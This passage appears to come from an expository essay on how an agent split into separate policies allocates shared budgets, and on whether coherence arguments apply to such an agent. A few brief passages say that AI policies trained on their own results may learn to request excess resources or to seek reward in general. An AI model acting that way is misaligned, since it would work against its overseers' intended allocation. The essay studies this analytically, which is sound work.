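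An advertiser with many customers can tolerate this better, because high spending on some customers offsets low spending on others. Even so, in 30 simulated runs with 1,000 customers, the total went over budget 13 times, by as much as 11.7%. Boutilier and Lu therefore also tried holding each customer's spending to a strict cap, and dividing the remaining money again at every step. The table shows the value each plan produced in a small model of shopping behaviour:

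| Total budget | Budget met on average | Strict cap for each customer | Money divided again at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 4,106 | 8,579 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 4,429 | 11,019 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 5,270 | 15,658 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 6,329 | 17,942 |

Strict caps reduced the value by at least half. A customer who has become likely to buy may need more than the original allowance, while another's allowance goes unspent. Dividing the money again at each step avoided this loss and kept the total within budget in all 100 runs. Boutilier and Lu took this approach from *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, by Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues. That paper's method also assumes that work on one task doesn't affect the state of any other.

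Dividing the money again at each step did worse in a larger model, which Boutilier and Lu built from a real advertiser's records. It lowered the value by 10% to 12%, and an equal split among customers would have done better. Their original plan beat an equal split by up to 6.5% in this model and by 8% to 13% in the small one. These gains are useful but much smaller than the loss from strict caps.

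Calculating the curves takes most of this method's computing time. In the small model, which has only 15 situations, the exact calculation took almost 18 minutes. An approximation took 29 seconds, with errors of at most 2.3%. Once the curves were ready, dividing the budget took about 1.5 milliseconds. The larger model has more than 450,000 situations, and even a rough calculation took over 19 minutes for each step of the plan.

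A company that can't go over its limit has to leave a margin. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2017) calculates the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent amounts is likely to stray from its average. Suppose 100 independent tasks each take between 0 and 2 hours. If the company plans for an average total of 70 hours, the chance of needing more than 100 is no more than exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. About 30 hours then usually go unused, unless the company can release them as tasks finish. The guarantee would no longer hold if one security emergency could lengthen many tasks at once, because the tasks wouldn't be independent.

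The rule for overspending can also change how policies plan. McKenna and colleagues compare a health service with a hard budget, which it may never exceed, to one with a soft budget. Because costs are uncertain, the service with a hard budget might have to offer no care at all to guarantee this, unless it can cut programmes as the bills come in. With a soft budget, the service only has to plan to stay within its limit on average, and a higher authority covers any deficit. But the authority can't easily check the plans, so managers have a reason to plan for too much. A security policy that received extra hours whenever it ran out could learn to do the same, especially if its designers trained it only on security results.

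### Internal trade and netting

Policies with their own budgets can also improve a poor division by trading with each other, as security and features did when they swapped engineer-hours at a rate of 3. Unlike a common price, trading needs no common scale, and each policy needs only its own exchange rate.

Trading hours between months can even correct a fixed split. In the earlier example with two months and two goals, B's policy could give up its 5 hours in the first month in return for A's 5 hours in the second, which would remove the waste. This works only if the policies can predict the second month's returns. The company must also enforce the agreement, because A receives B's hours a month before it has to give up its own.

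The company also needs a rule for setting the rate. Suppose it uses the midpoint of the rates the policies report. Honest reports of 4 and 2 give a rate of 3. If security reports 2.2 instead of 4, the rate falls to 2.1 and security keeps nearly all the gain. If features also exaggerates and reports 3, the policies no longer appear to have anything to trade, and both lose. Designers can reduce this problem by not rewarding a policy for getting a good rate.

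Even honest policies can trade the wrong amounts if they judge each resource separately. According to *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, people who do this trade more than people who consider the goods jointly when the goods are worth more together, and less when one can replace the other. Negotiating over computing hours and engineer-hours in separate rounds could therefore bring back the incoherence that trade is meant to remove.

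Netting keeps the company from paying outsiders to reverse its own trades. Suppose an outside firm sells engineer-hours for 3.5 computing hours each and buys them for 2.5. The company has an order to buy five engineer-hours for security and an order to sell three from features. If both orders go to the firm, the company pays 17.5 computing hours and receives 7.5, for a net cost of 10. If it first moves the three engineer-hours from features to security, it only has to buy two more, for 7 computing hours. It saves 1 computing hour, the gap between the firm's two prices, on each engineer-hour it matches internally.

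To match orders, the company has to hold them for a while. If it matches orders once a day, a trader can't buy an engineer-hour from features in the morning and sell it to security in the afternoon, but can still buy on Monday and sell on Tuesday. A longer wait prevents more of these trades but also delays urgent patches.

Matching orders in pairs would miss the earlier loop of three trades through features, security and purchasing. The company can find such a loop by adding up the changes in each resource across all pending orders. But a useful purchase in the same batch could hide the loss, so a thorough check needs the linear program that Nau describes.

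Netting does not resolve the underlying disagreement. If the company cancels the opposite bets that its purchasing and insurance policies make on a supplier's bankruptcy, it still has two estimates of that risk when it chooses a supplier.

### When the best combination is too hard to find

For some goals, no known method can find the best combination of choices in a reasonable time. Camara (2021) argues in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that this gives even a rational agent a reason to make decisions separately. An agent facing 100 decisions with two options each has about 10³⁰ combinations to choose from. A computer checking a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years, while judging each decision alone takes 200 evaluations.

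Some goals may allow a shortcut, and Camara asks which ones do. A way of choosing is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. It is rational if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The simplest result relies on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of the theoretical computer scientists polled believed the conjecture.

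The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a set of gambles. The puzzle is a list of statements, such as "A or B" and "C or not A", and the task is to choose which letters are true so that as many statements as possible hold. Suppose a lottery draws one statement at random, and the agent chooses "true" or "false" for each letter. For the letter A, "true" pays 1 if the drawn statement contains A, and "false" pays 1 if it contains "not A". Suppose also that the agent needs only one payment, so its utility is the largest payoff it receives. It then gets 1 exactly when its choices make the drawn statement hold, so its expected utility is the share of statements that hold. An agent that could always maximise its expected utility quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

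Camara extends the argument to every utility function that treats the decisions alike, unless it has the form

*u*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

With a utility function of this form, the agent loses nothing by making each decision separately. An investor who cares only about total income must therefore be risk-neutral to be both rational and tractable. This is stricter than the earlier result, which also allowed constant absolute risk aversion, because Camara's menus include related risks.

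If the decisions aren't alike, a stronger conjecture allows some links between them. Camara's example is a person choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. The person can work out the best purchases for each location, treating sunscreen and coats separately, and then choose the location. Similarly, a software company could have its security and features policies each prepare a plan for every cloud provider before it picks a provider. As the number of decisions grows, this stays manageable only if the links between them remain sparse.

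An agent whose goal doesn't fit these forms faces what Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, calls a choice trilemma. For many goals, its choices can't be at once tractable, consistent with some utility function, and guaranteed to achieve a fixed share of the best possible result, though any two of these are possible. Camara's example is an insurer that must accept or reject many contracts and whose utility is the logarithm of a constant plus its total income. A greedy method, which builds up a solution by repeatedly taking the best next step, guarantees at least half of the best possible expected utility. But no tractable method that is consistent with a utility function can guarantee any fixed share, however small. So an observer can't conclude that the insurer chose badly just because no utility function explains its choices.

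These theorems give less support to separate policies when they share a budget. They apply to menus where each choice remains available regardless of what the agent chooses elsewhere. A binding budget violates this condition, because giving 70 of the 100 hours to security rules out giving 70 to features. Camara's definition of narrow bracketing also applies only to menus without such conflicts. The difficulty still carries over, since requiring an agent to handle budgets as well as these simpler menus can reduce the set of tractable goals but not enlarge it.

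If policies share a budget, additive values don't guarantee that separate decisions are harmless, because two policies that ignore each other can together request more hours than the company has. When returns diminish smoothly, charging both policies the same price per hour solves this quickly. With indivisible projects, choosing the best set is a version of the knapsack problem. That problem is hard in general, but standard methods work well when the budget is a modest whole number of hours.

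The theorems also describe how the work grows with the number of decisions, and don't restrict what an agent can do on any particular menu. As Camara notes, a program could memorise the best answers to a finite list of menus. A company dividing 100 hours between two policies can try all 101 whole-hour divisions.

A difficult worst case doesn't prevent an agent from coordinating most of the time. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, considers a method that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. If the method hasn't finished after a minute, an agent could stop it and settle for a weaker choice. This agent would choose the best option 99% of the time, which fails the strict definition of rationality but may be good enough for a company.

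### When attention is costly

Kőszegi and Matějka offer a different reason for keeping budgets separate, which is that finding out how much to spend takes attention. In a simple version of their model, a person buys *y*₁ dinners out and *y*₂ theatre tickets to maximise

(4 + *x*₁)*y*₁ + (4 + *x*₂)*y*₂ − *y*₁²/2 − *y*₂²/2 − *y*₁*y*₂/2 − (*y*₁ + *y*₂).

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent changes in how attractive each good is this month, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The term −*y*₁*y*₂/2 means that each good partly replaces the other. The person has time to learn only one of four things: *x*₁, *x*₂, their sum or their difference.

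Learning the difference adds 1 unit of utility on average, because it shows which good to favour. Learning *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone adds 2/3, and learning the sum, which helps only in setting total spending, adds 1/3. The person therefore learns the difference and always buys 4 units in total, so the entertainment budget is fixed but the split between dinners and tickets varies. The person buys 3 dinners and 1 ticket if dinners are more attractive by 1, and 2 of each if there is no difference.

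In the full model, people with high enough attention costs set fixed budgets for groups of goods that can replace each other. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that the same reasoning applies to time, as when a student sets aside a fixed number of hours for different ways of studying for an exam. If the goods work better together, it is more useful to learn the total, so people vary the total and buy the goods in fixed proportions. A fixed budget for security work therefore makes most sense when the options within security can replace one another and the total needed is fairly predictable.

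How much a fixed budget costs depends on how much conditions change. Suppose the software company keeps its 36/64 division while security's returns rise by 10%, from 6√*x* to 6.6√*x*. The company loses only about $110 by not moving any hours. If the returns triple, perhaps because researchers have found many serious flaws at once, it loses about $25,000, or 13% of the possible revenue. The company could avoid the largest losses, and spend much less attention on adjusting budgets, by moving hours only when the policies' marginal returns are far apart, as in the second case, where the next hour is worth $1,500 in security and $500 in features.

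Separate decisions can also arise without fixed budgets. *A Theory of Narrow Thinking* (Lian, 2020) treats one person as several selves with the same goal but different information. The self that buys food knows the price of food but has only a vague idea of the price of petrol, and the self that buys petrol has the opposite problem. In models like Kőszegi and Matějka's, by contrast, all of a person's decisions draw on the same imperfect information.

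When the price of food changes in Lian's model, food purchases respond partly as a fully informed shopper's would and partly as if the person had ignored petrol altogether. In a simple case with two goods, the weight on ignoring petrol is

(1 − *λ*)/(1 − *λg*),

where *λ* measures how precisely the petrol self knows the price of food, and *g* measures how strongly the two purchases affect each other, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With *g* at 0.5, raising *λ* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this weight from 67% to 18%. Better communication can therefore remove most of the problem without merging the decisions, provided the policies share a goal.

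Lian's shopper, however, can save what is left after the separate purchases, or borrow if they exceed the budget. A company that can't borrow computing hours needs another way to keep its policies within the limit.

In Fallucchi and Kaufmann's experiment, workers ignored required tasks that were trivial to add in. This is evidence that the effort of paying attention doesn't fully explain how people behave. Lian could reply that information on a page doesn't always come to mind. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that people may arrive at their budgets by trial and error and then keep the habits that worked. A habit of deciding separately could save effort overall and still lead to mistakes when adding is easy.

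Designers have less reason to build that habit into a program, which can easily add up the hours its policies have requested. The case for fixed budgets based on attention costs is stronger when estimating the returns takes a lot of computation, as it did for Boutilier and Lu's larger advertising model.

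## Whether coherence arguments apply to an agent made of separate policies

A company that could coordinate its policies cheaply, and doesn't, seems to be making a mistake. Coherence arguments go further and predict that a capable agent will stop making such mistakes and come to act as if it maximised one utility function. Most of these arguments concern a single agent with a single set of preferences. For a decomposed agent, they need four premises:

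1. The waste is a loss to someone, by that person's or policy's own standards.
2. The agent meets situations in which its incoherence costs it something.
3. Something then corrects the fault, such as the agent itself, its designers or competition.
4. The corrected agent acts as if it had one utility function.

### Whose loss it is

Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* discusses a case that the philosopher David Christensen published in 1991. A husband and wife share a bank account. He puts the chance of rain at 25%, and she puts it at 50%. A bookmaker offers him a bet that wins $1 if the day stays dry and loses $3 if it rains, then offers her one that wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it doesn't. Each thinks the bet is fair and accepts, and together they lose $1 whatever the weather.

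Christensen found it obvious that spouses may disagree about the weather, and concluded that a sure loss doesn't prove a group irrational. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom replied that a couple would be irrational if they kept losing joint money this way when they could talk to each other.

Easwaran and Stern are closer to Rowbottom. They argue that the members of a group have reason to be coherent when they share a value and can coordinate to promote it. If the husband buys food for a picnic because he expects sun, and the wife buys a roast because she expects rain, they pay for two dinners and eat one. They should have agreed on a forecast or bought food that suits either weather. But if nothing they are doing together depends on the weather, they can go on disagreeing. The small chance that a clever bookmaker will exploit their disagreement isn't reason enough to resolve it.

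By this test, the software company's policies clearly ought to be coherent if both exist to bring in revenue. A 90/10 split of the computing hours loses nearly 18% of that revenue, which is a loss by either policy's standard. If the policies have separate goals, dividing both resources equally still gives both policies lower scores than they could have, since five swaps would raise the scores from 70 and 60 to 75 and 65. The company's owner wants both security and features, and would prefer the higher scores whatever weight each deserves.

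Now suppose there is no owner. Two strangers each have 50 computing hours and 5 engineer-hours, and value them as the two policies do. They would gain the same ten points by swapping, but they never meet. Economists would call the result inefficient, but neither stranger has made a mistake or turned down anything better. Likewise, if two policies have unrelated goals and separate stocks, and nobody cares about both, they miss a possible gain without anyone having chosen irrationally.

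Sharing a value isn't enough without a way to coordinate. In another of Easwaran and Stern's examples, two members of Congress from the same party stake the party's popularity on the stock market, one expecting a rise and the other a fall, so the party loses a point in the polls either way. The two should have talked to each other to avoid this. If the second person is instead a donor whom the law bars from coordinating with the first, the party loses just as much, but Easwaran and Stern don't call the pair irrational.

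Domain policies are often in the donor's position, because their designers gave them no way to communicate. Whether they could have coordinated depends on whether we include their designers. Easwaran and Stern give the example of someone who drinks too much and can't remember in the morning what they learned the night before. By morning the person can do no better, but they could have stayed sober. Similarly, we can fault the designers of a decomposed agent without calling either policy irrational.

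Policies that share a pot have something in common even when their goals are unrelated. Suppose the trader buys an engineer-hour from the features policy for 2.1 computing hours and sells it to the security policy for 3.9. This lowers both scores by 1.8 points if the policies draw on one pot, but raises both by 0.1 if each has its own stock. A money pump is therefore better evidence of irrationality when the pot is shared. With separate stocks, the complaint has to come from an owner who notices the missed gains. Easwaran and Stern can allow for such differences because they treat shared values and the ability to coordinate as matters of degree.

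They also accept that one mind can hold harmless contradictions. The philosopher David Lewis believed that a street in his town ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The contradiction didn't matter because he used the street to get around town and the railway to reach other cities. Domain policies can also disagree without harm until a decision depends on both or they draw on a shared budget.

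### Whether the costly situations arise

Most theorems that people cite for the coherence argument don't connect incoherent preferences to losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, but doesn't mention dominated options. The theorem about sure-loss bets does involve dominated options, but it restricts degrees of belief, not preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. That theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes the agent can already rank every outcome. To show that violating one of the coherence conditions leads to a loss, we also have to assume that the agent will receive the damaging offers and accept them.

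The philosopher Elliott Thornley doubts that coherence arguments apply to agents that can't compare all their options. Suppose a company has no preference between a patch for its payment system and a new search function, and still has none when a spare computing hour is added to the patch. The company isn't indifferent, because then the extra hour would make it prefer the patch. Its preferences are incomplete. No utility function can describe them, because the patch would have to score the same as the search function both with and without the hour, even though the company prefers to have the hour.

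A trader might exploit the gap by offering the company the search function in exchange for the patch and the spare hour, then offering the patch alone in exchange for the search function. The company has no objection to either swap, but after both it has lost an hour. Thornley's answer, repeated in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), is a rule against choosing an option you like less than one you already turned down. The company would then refuse the second swap. The rule never requires it to act against its preferences, since it didn't prefer the patch to the search function.

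This defence needs a memory of what the agent has turned down, and separate policies don't share one. Suppose the features policy makes the first swap and the security policy makes the second. The features policy gave up the patch with the spare hour, but it never sees the second offer. The security policy is offered a patch in exchange for a search function, and it hasn't turned anything down. Both policies follow Thornley's rule, and the company still loses the hour. To prevent this, the company needs one record that covers both domains and a way to refuse trades based on that record.

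The record can be as simple as a list of past holdings. Suppose the company has a shared budget of 100 computing hours and 10 engineer-hours, and the features policy sells an engineer-hour for 2.1 computing hours. If the security policy then bought one back for 3.9, the company would have 98.2 computing hours and 10 engineer-hours. A program could use the list to block this purchase without any information about either policy's goals, because the purchase would leave the company with fewer computing hours than it started with and no more engineer-hours.

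Avoiding sure losses is a much lower standard than trading well. The same program would let the features policy go on selling at 2.1 until the pot held 121 computing hours and no engineer-hours. The features score would rise from 120 to 121, and the security score would fall from 140 to 121. The company wouldn't have chosen a dominated option, because one goal would have gained. But to want this result, it would have to value a point of features more than 19 times as highly as a point of security.

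The company also can't use a record of refusals to find an improvement that nobody has proposed, such as the five swaps. Thornley's Caprice Rule is broader and covers missed gains. Under this rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is better by at least one of its utility functions and at least as good by all the others, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. To follow the rule, the company would need to know which trades are available in both domains, not only which ones it has refused.

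*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that a related rule works in general. At each step, the agent considers whole plans, keeps those its preferences allow, and picks one that no other remaining plan beats when judged from an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee, even when chance affects which choices it will face. But the guarantee covers only the decisions in the plan, so a security policy that plans all its own work this way is protected only within security, where it was already safe.

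### What would repair the fault

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that an agent doesn't need to fill gaps in its preferences. His example is a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it has. Nobody can exploit the committee, though no utility function over toppings describes its preferences. Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

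Similarly, whether a market accepts an offer can depend on which traders hold the wealth, even if prices and total holdings are the same. Competition tends to remove waste, but Wentworth saw no reason for it to remove this dependence on history. The software company also buys engineer-hours offered at 3 computing hours each when the security policy holds the computing hours, but refuses the same offer when the features policy holds them.

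Unlike the members of Wentworth's committee, each domain policy can act alone. If both had to approve every use of the shared pot, the security policy would have vetoed the sale of an engineer-hour for 2.1 computing hours, the features policy would have vetoed the purchase for 3.9, and the trader would have earned nothing. Without vetoes, the company's choices form a cycle, so the defence of incomplete preferences doesn't cover them. But requiring both policies to approve may lead the company to turn down changes that would help both goals in the long run.

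Wentworth changed his mind because of that missed gain. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, had argued that the members of such a committee would make contracts with each other and so become a single maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument using the example of two people who share a pizza. John scores pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David scores anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

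Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

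If the pair starts with anchovy two-thirds of the time, David would gain nothing from giving up both vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the contract randomize. If David gives up the veto with probability one half, anchovy stays at two-thirds and both people gain a third of a point. Once a contract removes both vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and one utility function can describe its choices.

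Wentworth and Lorell point out weaknesses in the argument. It assumes that the parts ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. It also assumes that they expect the same offers. If David thought they would start with anchovy 80% of the time and John thought 20%, no choice of probabilities in the contract would make it attractive to both. The parts may also fail to agree on how to divide the gain.

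One commenter adds that contracts can cost more than they save, and cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that people with private information can't always complete worthwhile trades. The software company has this problem if its policies misreport their exchange rates to get a better deal.

Thornley objects that contracts give a far-sighted agent nothing it lacks. If it knows which trades are coming, it can follow the Caprice Rule and get the pepperoni without filling the gaps in its preferences. If it doesn't know, it never learns that pepperoni was available, so it has no more reason to change than someone who failed to buy a winning lottery ticket. Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will meet. Thornley replies that such an agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what might follow and apply the Caprice Rule to the lotteries.

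Thornley allows one exception, where a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Domain policies normally fit this exception, because each is built to ignore other domains, while their designers can look at all the domains together. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore stronger for a decomposed agent than for the single agent Thornley has in mind, as long as the designers do look at the total across domains.

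Even a far-sighted designer may not gain by filling every gap. Suppose the designer can commit the company to choosing either the patch or the search function. Choosing the function might lead to an offer of a better patch, or choosing the patch might lead to an offer of a better function. Exactly one of these offers exists, and each is equally likely. If the company chooses the patch with probability *p*, its chance of missing the better offer is

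0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is. Committing helps only when one offer is more likely than the other. If the better patch has a 60% chance, always choosing the function lowers the risk to 40%.

It is also unclear whether an incoherent agent has a reason of its own to change. If the agent values an engineer-hour at both 4 and 2 computing hours, then it values 4 computing hours the same as 2. Going from 4 hours to 2 doesn't make it worse off by its own standards, so it has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

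This puzzle depends on one set of preferences containing both exchange rates, and neither of the company's policies has both. Each policy prefers more hours to fewer, so both lose by the trader's cycle of trades, which drains the shared budget. But the policies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither can stop the loss alone, and the pressure to stop it has to come from outside them.

For an AI system, that pressure could come from training, and its effect depends on which results the designers reward. When the 100 computing hours are split equally, one more hour brings in about $420 in security and $570 in features. If the designers train the security policy on total revenue, it learns to request less, because taking an hour from features lowers the total by about $150. If they train it on security revenue alone, it learns to request more, because the same hour adds about $420. Even at the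 best division, an extra hour would add $500 to security revenue, so the policy would still learn to request more. Training each policy on its own results can therefore make it locally coherent while making the joint allocation worse.

Training on the total also has limits, because it is much more likely to remove large losses than small ones. The equal split loses only 1% of revenue, and normal variation in results could easily hide a difference that small.

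The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests another way for separate habits to merge. In it, more varied training makes a general strategy of seeking reward more likely to win out over behaviours that earn reward without aiming for it. But a model that seeks reward everywhere doesn't necessarily use one exchange rate. If its designers reward security results in some tasks and feature results in others, it can still give up 4 computing hours for an engineer-hour in the security tasks and trade an engineer-hour for 2 computing hours in the feature tasks.

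There is some evidence that AI models' preferences become more coherent as the models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found fewer circular preferences in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. These cycles include those caused by a model favouring an option for its position in the question. The comparison doesn't establish why more capable models had fewer cycles, and it measured cycles within one set of choices, not exchange rates across domains.

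Having fewer cycles also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. Suppose a model has one ranking but makes random errors. If it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule far more often than random errors could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

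A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking. The estimated number of rankings varied from 1 to almost 5, although the method became less reliable at 5. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking for moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes but about three for jokes. Chawla and colleagues treat the rankings as a description of behaviour, not as parts found inside the models. In their description, the ranking behind each answer is chosen at random, whereas the policy a decomposed agent uses depends on the domain. In both cases, averaging all the answers can hide the disagreement.

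### Whether the repaired agent has one utility function

If something corrects the fault and returns are concave, the earlier result about weights implies that the new plan maximises some weighted sum of the agent's goals. Each policy can still keep its own goal if both trade computing hours for engineer-hours at the same rate, so the security policy doesn't have to give weight to features.

The company then looks from outside as if it had one goal, at least in small trades. If both policies' exchange rates have moved to 3 computing hours per engineer-hour, a trader can't buy engineer-hours from either policy at 2.5 computing hours or sell them at 3.5. A large trade could move the two rates apart again, and the policies would then need new prices.

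Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* claims no more than this for such theorems. They describe how we can view an agent's behaviour and don't specify what happens inside it, so the separate goals inside the company don't count against Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky also emphasises that coherence doesn't determine what an agent should value, or how much.

The software company's possible divisions show how little it determines. Treat security and features as separate goals, with scores of 6√*x* and 8√*y*. Each division of the 100 hours below maximises a weighted sum, where security has a weight of 1:

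| Hours for security / features | Weight on features |
|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.25 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.75 |
| 10 / 90 | 2.25 |

All three companies are coherent. Knowing this tells us that they don't waste hours, but not whether they protect their customers' data.

The weights also have to stay the same across decisions. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of a fixed monthly split, each month's division can maximise some weighted sum while the two months together are dominated.

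Many predictions about advanced AI assume more than this. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) describes a strongly coherent system as one that has permanent final goals and chooses every action to maximise one fixed utility function. It argues that people, animals and trained AI models instead have values that influence them only in some contexts. One commenter expects such values to interfere with each other less over time, but expects the agent never to become a maximiser in everything it does, because it would have to change itself in ways its present values oppose. Policies that share prices but keep their goals fit this description well.

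Another commenter answers that an agent with such values could still build a separate system that maximises one function. If the software company commissioned a purchasing program to maximise a weighted sum, it would have to choose the weights explicitly, and the program might apply them far outside the conditions the company's policies were meant for.

An agent can also avoid waste without any single function of this kind. When each goal's score is the square of its hours, an equal split of one budget is undominated, but no weights make it the best choice. For independent risks, two policies that both use one of Mu and colleagues' averaged certainty equivalents never combine into a dominated gamble, although neither maximises expected utility. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow its rule indefinitely without filling them all.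 If the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead and no new options appear, it fills none. If new options appear, there is a permanent limit on how many it fills.

Yudkowsky also defends treating a powerful AI as coherent even if it isn't perfectly so. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable AI will sometimes make circular choices. But if the AI can't find a mistake because the calculation is too hard, we won't find it either, so we can't use the mistake to predict what the AI will do or to gain an advantage over it.

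This argument is persuasive for mistakes that are hard to calculate. But anyone who sees both policies' trades can find the gap between 4 and 2 by comparing the two numbers. A decomposed agent could be far better than people at security and at features and still leave this gap, because looking for it is not part of either policy's task.

We also have to see both domains. A customer who deals only with the features policy sees an agent that consistently values an engineer-hour at 2 computing hours. If the customer assumes that the whole company uses this rate, they will underestimate by half how many computing hours it would trade for an engineer-hour spent fixing a security flaw.

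### When the policies cannot share everything

Some groups share a goal but can't exchange all the information they would need to be fully coherent. Easwaran and Stern argue that such a group should be as coherent as it can. They mention proposals to measure incoherence by the size of the sure loss it allows, so that a group can aim to reduce the loss even if it can't eliminate it.

Suppose the company's security rules let its two policies share only one number a month, which they use to agree on an exchange rate of 3 computing hours per engineer-hour. By the end of the month, changes in the work have moved their rates to 3.2 and 2.8. A trader could then gain up to 0.4 computing hours per engineer-hour traded, compared with 2 before. The company is still jointly incoherent in the strict sense, but it has cut the possible loss per trade by four-fifths without its policies sharing any details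 of the work.

A policy may also need to agree with others outside the agent. Easwaran and Stern describe a chemist who also belongs to a church and leads a political party. If these groups hold different views, the chemist can't agree with all of them and stay consistent from one hour to the next. Similarly, a security policy might use risk estimates that many companies share so that they can respond to attacks together. Replacing those estimates with ones that match the features policy would make the company more coherent but the joint defence less coherent. Easwaran and Stern don't offer a general rule for choosing between coherence within an agent and coherence with outside groups.
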